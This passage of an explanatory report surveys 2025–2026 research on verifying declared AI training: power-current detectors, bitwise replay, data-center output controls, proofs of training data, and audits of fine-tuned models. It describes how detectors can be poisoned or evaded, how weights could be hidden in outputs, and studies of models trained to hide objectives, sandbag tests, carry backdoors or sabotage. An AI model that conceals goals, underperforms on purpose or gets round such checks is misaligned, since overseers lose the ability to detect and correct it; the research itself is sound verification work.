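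A detector like this has to learn what forbidden work looks like. In November 2026, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested a detector that instead learns only from recordings of declared work and flags anything that looks different. The declared work was answering queries and sitting idle, and the forbidden work was training. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 chip running a small model with 168 million weights.

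The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings of training, across five kinds of disguise. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared queries, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was idle for most of that time and spent less than half an hour answering queries, so the results can't exclude a rate of several false alarms an hour on a busy chip.

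The recordings of declared work are also a weak point, because the auditor makes them on the developer's own chip. Kimpson set the alarm threshold with 340 five-second recordings. Adding 18 recordings of training to them made the detector miss one disguised training run completely, without raising extra alarms on declared work. Testing the detector on ordinary training wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the detector still caught more than 99% of that training. An honest mistake could be as bad. When Kimpson taught the detector about only some of the declared work but set the threshold using a wider range of it, the detector missed all 188 episodes. An auditor therefore has to make sure that no training takes place during the recordings, and then test the detector with training that closely resembles declared work.

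Monitoring a whole data center would need fewer sensors. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, and this rhythm shows up in the power supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the software still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, this disguise multiplied the computation needed to reach the same result by nearly two or more. The researchers have not yet tested the software on measurements from a real data center.

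All four studies look for training disguised as something else or hidden among other work. None of them tests a case like the tutor's, where the declared job is itself training and a second training job might look much the same. Kimpson's approach could in principle be extended to it, since the approach only checks whether the current matches the declaration. But if the extra computation is inside the approved program, recordings of that program will include it, and the detector will learn to treat it as normal.

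### Checking outputs to the last bit

An extra computation can also leave traces in the declared results. Rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and that order can change with the number of queries it processes together. If a developer adds unreported queries, the last digits of the declared results may change.

Cankaya found that, with a few exceptions, an auditor can exactly reproduce these small differences, which used to look like noise. The auditor must know the chip type, the model's weights, how the developer divided the model among chips, the software versions, and how many queries ran together at each step. The exceptions came from certain software for compressed models that adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates several Nvidia chips on ordinary processors. In one test, it matched all 71 million intermediate values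 from part of a small Qwen model.

The auditor needs to check only a sample of the developer's records. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

This method detects an extra computation only if it changes the rounding. In Cankaya's tests, changing the number of simultaneous queries sometimes did not change the results. When the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, the number had no effect. A second job that took turns with the declared one, or ran on other chips, would probably not change the declared outputs.

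Cankaya tested only query answering. Training involves additional steps, and common software for some of them adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Software that adds them in a fixed order also exists, and Cankaya says developers of frontier models already prefer it. The same approach might therefore work for the tutor's training, but these experiments don't establish that.

### Controlling what leaves the data center

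An auditor who can't detect a hidden job may still be able to stop anyone from using its results. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing a device on every data connection between a data center and the outside world to record a hash of everything that passes through. The auditor could later pick some of the hashes, and the developer would have to produce the matching data and show that declared work accounts for it. The device would also overwrite parts of the network messages that could carry hidden information, and remove signals in their timing. Cankaya and colleagues say this would stop the results of hidden workloads from leaving the data center, but would not directly prevent the workloads themselves. So far they have published a design but no working device.

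A model's answers to users are harder to control because they have to leave the provider's servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who hides a stolen model's weights in those answers. Rinberg and colleagues explain in an online summary that AI services now produce so much text that a simple cap on uploads is no longer enough. But an auditor who knows the random seed used to generate the answers can check how closely they match what the model should have produced. That leaves an attacker much less freedom to choose words that carry a message.

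*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* applies the same idea to undeclared work in general. The developer would have to show that permitted computations predict randomly chosen outputs well, and the auditor would treat the unpredictable remainder as possible leakage:

possible leakage = number of tokens × unexplained bits per token

For example, if a service sent out two trillion tokens a day and each had 0.01 unexplained bits, up to 2.5 gigabytes could leak daily. At that rate, a secretly trained 16-gigabyte tutor model could leak out in about a week. The 2026 proposal includes a plan for a prototype but no test results.

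To detect the hidden job itself, the auditor would need to monitor traffic between the chips. According to Baker and colleagues, a single monitoring device could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it would have to take samples or analyze the traffic immediately. Nobody yet knows how to confirm from such traffic that the chips ran only the declared code. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a simpler test, which checks a data center's work for a property called compartmentalization. The paper argues that query answering naturally has this property and that frontier training cannot. The test could expose frontier training in a data center that claims only to answer queries, but it couldn't show whether a declared frontier training run contained anything extra, because the declared run would fail the test anyway.

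Controls on outgoing data are also weaker for training than for answering queries, because the developer has permission to take the finished model out. Baker and colleagues point out that a harmless-looking output could contain the encoded weights of a forbidden model. If the hidden computation has changed the tutor, the developer doesn't need to encode anything, because the 16-gigabyte file that the auditor expects already contains the effects of the unapproved objective.

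## What replaying the run and testing the finished model add

Replaying a training run shows whether the declared data produced the weights, but not what the model learned from that data. If the developer also trained the tutor on 50,000 hidden pairs, re-running the declared job gives different weights, which shows that the declaration was false. If the tutor instead picked up a preference for one publisher from the approved pairs, the re-run gives the same weights, including the preference, and the declaration passes because it was accurate.

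A replay can't expose a hidden lesson because it keeps the data fixed. The auditor would have to test a trained tutor to find a preference, then train on different data and compare the results to find out whether the data caused it. But replay makes those tests more useful by narrowing down where a fault could come from. If it shows that nothing undeclared went into the tutor, any fault must come from the pairs, the code, the starting weights or the random numbers. Forethought suggests that AI companies could use its proposed tamper-proof record in this way to inform audits of the finished model.

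### Proof of training data

Choi and colleagues, who proposed deriving seeds from the dataset, call a method for checking a declared dataset a "proof-of-training-data" if it meets two conditions:

- An honest developer passes with high probability, despite small rounding differences between chips.
- A developer that declares a different dataset from the one it used fails with high probability, however it prepares the false declaration, as long as the computation is feasible.

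The second condition is demanding because a proof of training data has to defeat even a developer willing to use more computing power than honest training would take. Earlier research on "proof-of-learning", which lets a developer show that it did the work of training a model, only had to defeat cheats who use less. Choi and colleagues offer a set of tests that together catch the known ways of cheating, but they do not have a method that provably meets the definition.

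The developer first hands over a transcript of the run, which contains the data in order, the code and settings, and checkpoints saved at regular intervals. A segment is the training between two consecutive checkpoints. A government that repeated the whole run for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Choi and colleagues therefore test every segment with a method that needs little computing power, and repeat the training for only a few segments.

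The cheap test relies on memorisation. Just after a model trains on an example, it predicts that example slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. For an example d and a checkpoint W,

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on unseen text at W − loss on d at W

The auditor measures how much this rises over the segment in which the developer says it used the example. Suppose the pair about ice belongs to the seventh segment, and take some invented losses:

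| Checkpoint | Average loss on unseen pairs | Loss on the ice pair | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the segment | 2.00 | 2.01 | −0.01 |
| After the segment | 1.98 | 1.90 | 0.08 |

The rise of 0.09 fits the declaration. If the developer had skipped the pair or made up the second checkpoint, this rise would usually not appear. One pair is weak evidence, but Choi and colleagues found that the pattern was clear when they averaged over just 1% of a segment's data.

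In the expensive test, the auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the segment's declared data and compares the result with the next checkpoint:

error = distance between the repeated and declared checkpoints / distance the weights moved during the segment

An error close to zero means that the declared data accounts for nearly all of the movement.

### What the tests caught in GPT-2

Choi and colleagues tried the tests on a small version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. The run had 18,000 steps with a checkpoint after every 1,000, which made 18 segments. They then simulated four kinds of false declaration:

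| False declaration | What the memorisation test showed | What else gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the records of two separate runs | The model's memory of earlier segments stopped abruptly at the join | The weights jumped at the join |
| Inventing checkpoints to smooth over the jump | The usual rise was missing | Nothing in the loss on unseen text |
| Skipping some of a segment's data | A clear difference from an honest segment, even when only 5% was missing | Repeating the segment would confirm it |
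| Training on extra data in one segment | Nothing | The weights moved unusually far, and repeating the segment gave a different result |

Extra data is the main worry with a hidden objective, and the test that needs little computation misses it because the auditor can't measure memorisation of text they have never seen. The experiment added either 50% more web text or 5% more data in the form of computer code. Choi and colleagues admit that their tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments and can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. The 250 poisoned documents that planted a backdoor in the 2025 study contain about 420,000 tokens, less than one of the 18,000 batches in this run.

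With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests took 1.3% as much compute as the original training. That figure doesn't include repeating any segments of the training, which also requires the auditor to have hardware that can reproduce the developer's results. Memorisation was easier to see in larger models, up to one billion weights, but weaker near the end of training, when the steps get smaller.

### How many segments to repeat

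Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the auditor repeats 20, chosen at random after the developer has handed over its checkpoints. If the developer altered a of the segments, the chance that at least one of them is among the 20 is about

1 − (1 − a/1000)^20

The chance of detection is then 2% for one altered segment, 18% for ten and 64% for fifty. It reaches 95% at about 140 altered segments. To have a 95% chance of finding a single altered segment, the auditor would need to repeat 950 segments.

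These figures assume that repeating an altered segment always reveals the change, but it can miss small additions. An auditor can do better than choosing entirely at random, though, by favoring segments in which the weights moved unusually far. Choi and colleagues also assume that a developer will lie only if it is very likely to get away with it. A 64% chance of exposure might deter a company with a reputation to lose, but a 2% chance probably wouldn't.

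The auditor could replay all of the tutor's own training instead of sampling it. Tuning an eight-billion-weight tutor takes only about a twenty-millionth of the computation of a frontier run, so an auditor with enough computing power for any replay could repeat all of the tuning. The auditor would still have to sample the training of the general-purpose model that the tutor started from, because that training was much larger.

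### Newer ways to verify a run

Three proposals from 2026 try to make replay more precise, cheaper for the auditor or more private.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, repeat honest training on ten kinds of chip to decide how much error to allow for differences between chips. They record how far the gradients differ and set the limit at three times the largest differences. They compare gradients because some training methods shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. They also compare the whole spread of differences, since a single total could hide a large change to a few weights. Their method wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest segments, even when they reused a limit from a different dataset. None of their attacks on language and image models succeeded, including one by an attacker who knew the limit and stayed within it. That same attack got past each of three older methods,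 including that of Choi and colleagues, in at least one setting.

OVIG is meant for a company that pays a contractor to train a model. The company publishes the dataset and settings. A committee repeats randomly chosen segments of the training, and the contractor loses a deposit if any segment fails the check. This protects the company from a contractor who secretly adds a backdoor, but the committee takes the company's dataset as given. If the tutoring developer chose the dataset, a contractor who trained on it faithfully would pass the check no matter what the pairs taught.

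*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) shifts most of the work to the developer. Its software records a fingerprint of the weights before and after every training step, along with a hash of the batch. It repeats about 1% of the steps as training proceeds and signs the results, and an auditor can check the record later without doing any training. In tests, the software almost always detected added, removed or swapped data at the levels that earlier studies had found sufficient for poisoning. Liu and Sharma spread these changes evenly over the run, which makes detection easier. If the software repeats 1% of steps at random, it has a 92% chance of repeating at least one altered step when 250 were altered, but only a 1% chance when one was.

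An auditor can also check the record to see whether the developer used a particular item. That would settle a dispute about whether a certain textbook was in the tutor's data, but it would not show what the tutor learned from it. The auditor also has to trust a program that runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to make its signatures hard to forge, and they describe its resistance to forgery as an engineering assumption.

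A zero-knowledge proof would convince an auditor that a calculation is correct without revealing the data or the weights. Baker and colleagues estimated that existing methods would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a different design could cut the extra cost to a few per cent.

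In their design, the chips train normally while the developer publishes hashes of its data, starting weights and intermediate results. A device records the traffic between machines, so the developer can't invent a run. The auditor later picks some steps, and the developer proves that randomly chosen numbers in those steps are correct. If the auditor checks 4,605 numbers, an error that affects 1% of the numbers in those steps has a probability of about 0.99^4605, or 10⁻²⁰, of escaping detection. An error that affects far fewer numbers is more likely to escape.

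So far this is only a blueprint, with 13 unsolved problems. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a working proof of concept would take about three years. The blueprint would cover the first and largest stage of a general-purpose model's training, the stage the tutoring auditor knows least about. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, or models that use only some of their weights for each token.

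| Proposal | Extra cost | What the auditor relies on | Check on the content of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1.3% of training, plus any repeated segments | Full access to the data and weights | None |
| Su and colleagues | 14.3% more computation | An honest majority on the committee and an honestly measured limit | None |
| Liu and Sharma | Up to 19% more time for a model with two billion weights | A program on the developer's machine | None, but the record shows whether an item was used |
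| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | An estimated 2–10% | Cryptography and a monitor on the network | The share of items that a public classifier flags |

The last proposal is the only one that addresses what the data contains. The developer could prove that an agreed classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, flags no more than a certain share of the training data. This might work well for a ban on weapons data. It would be much weaker against a hidden lesson, because the developer could run the public classifier beforehand and change whatever it flagged. With subliminal learning, there may also be nothing for a classifier to flag.

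### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

If the lesson is in the approved pairs, the auditor has to find it in the finished tutor. In 2025 Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could do this. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the language model without knowing what they were looking for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective.

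*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model about its objective had a 0% success rate in that game under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that a person can often interpret, could recover the objective.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that played it many times, which gives better evidence about which tools helped. A single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions and often stuck with its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a program that searched the training data by meaning were key to winning.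 The researchers had developed the agents on this same game, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

The result suggests that an auditor should keep the dataset after approving it. Someone who reads a million tutoring pairs before training doesn't know what to look for, but an auditor who notices that the finished tutor keeps naming one publisher can search the pairs for that publisher and see where the habit came from. This works only if the data mentions the behaviour. A search would find nothing in number sequences generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats, so with data of that kind the auditor would lose one of the two tools that mattered most in the game.

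### Models that resist testing

AuditBench tests auditors on a much wider range of models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country in discussions of policy. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the model not to confess in two ways. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. In each investigation, it could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

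The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58%. A second AI model wrote many different openings, and the target continued them as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. White-box tools, which examine or alter the model's internal activity, helped with some models but never matched the best black-box tools overall.

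Audit success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. Models that had read documents describing the behaviour were the easiest to audit, with an average success rate of 51% for those with the weaker training against confessing. Models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training averaged 22%, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. Tutoring pairs are example conversations, so a lesson hidden in them may also be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may still be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour arose less directly, because this kind of narrow training changes a small and interpretable part of a model.

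Sometimes the agent had good evidence and failed to use it. For one model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder pointed to features about programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It also followed false leads from noisy tools.

False alarms were the main problem in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that hide their abilities during tests. One team prepared five models, two of which hid their abilities. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the auditors. After 160 hours of work, the auditing team had wrongly flagged all three harmless models and caught only one of the two that were hiding their abilities.

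In a second round, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single worked example of the test task was enough to bring out the full ability of both guilty models. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Removing the concealment was therefore easier than identifying which models had it. Taylor and colleagues caution that their guilty models may have been unusually easy to correct with training. They also had only one auditing team and ten models, counting a practice game, so they can't estimate how often such audits would fail.

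Auditors do much better when the model isn't trying to hide what it is doing. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026) that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones. The three models had not been trained to conceal their sabotage.

Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits can miss narrow hidden loyalties, which affect a model's behaviour only in particular circumstances. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data did identify poisoned examples, though less precisely as those examples became rarer. But reading the data works best when the bad behaviour is written out in the examples, which is not the case with a subliminal lesson.

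### Comparing the tutor with the model it came from

An auditor who has the starting weights can look for what training changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave a tuned model and its original the same 10,000 unrelated texts. They averaged the difference between the two models' internal activity over the first five tokens of each text and translated it into words. They also amplified the difference while the tuned model answered ordinary questions, to see what it would bring up.

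The 33 models in the study had been trained on narrow datasets, such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking cakes. An AI agent with the comparison results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only talk to the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

One of the 33 was a subliminal learning model, a Qwen model that had developed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. The comparison turned up words including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent correctly concluded that the training had been about cats and pets. No inspector had been able to see this in the numbers. The comparison didn't need the training data or any prior suspicion about animals, and unlike STIFLE it didn't need several datasets from the same teacher. But this result comes from one model with one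 simple preference.

The method works because every example in a narrow dataset pushes the model in some shared direction, and the resulting shift appears even when the model processes unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated data into the training, most of this trace disappeared, although the models sometimes also learned less of what they were meant to learn. A million tutoring answers on many subjects are more like the mixed data than the narrow data. Their most obvious shared feature is a patient way of explaining things to children, which might mask a faint preference for one publisher.

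*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) compared several methods of this kind on models with backdoors. The methods turn changes in a model's weights, internal activity or outputs into ranked lists of words. The best method, which examined the weights, placed a word that revealed the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The auditor didn't need to know the trigger or see the training data. But all 12 settings used one model with four billion weights, and no single method withstood every attempt to evade it.

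The scores also depend on knowing which word to look for. The researchers knew it, but an auditor would have long lists of words and would have to decide which were suspicious. To check for false leads, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections turned out to be ordinary effects of the training. The tutoring auditor could make a similar control by training a second tutor on the same questions with answers from a trusted source, using the software and hardware already in place for replaying the run.

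Comparing the finished model with the general-purpose model it started from shows only what changed during the training in between. If the general-purpose model already had a backdoor, both models would have it, and the comparison might not reveal it. Some backdoors may also be undetectable even with full access to the weights, as the theorems on tampered random numbers show for simpler networks.

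An audit also covers only the weights the auditor examined. Forethought suspects that frontier AI companies can't yet reliably prevent someone from swapping a widely used model for another. A replay identifies the exact weights that the approved data produced, and the auditor can run every test on them, but the company still has to show that pupils are using those weights.
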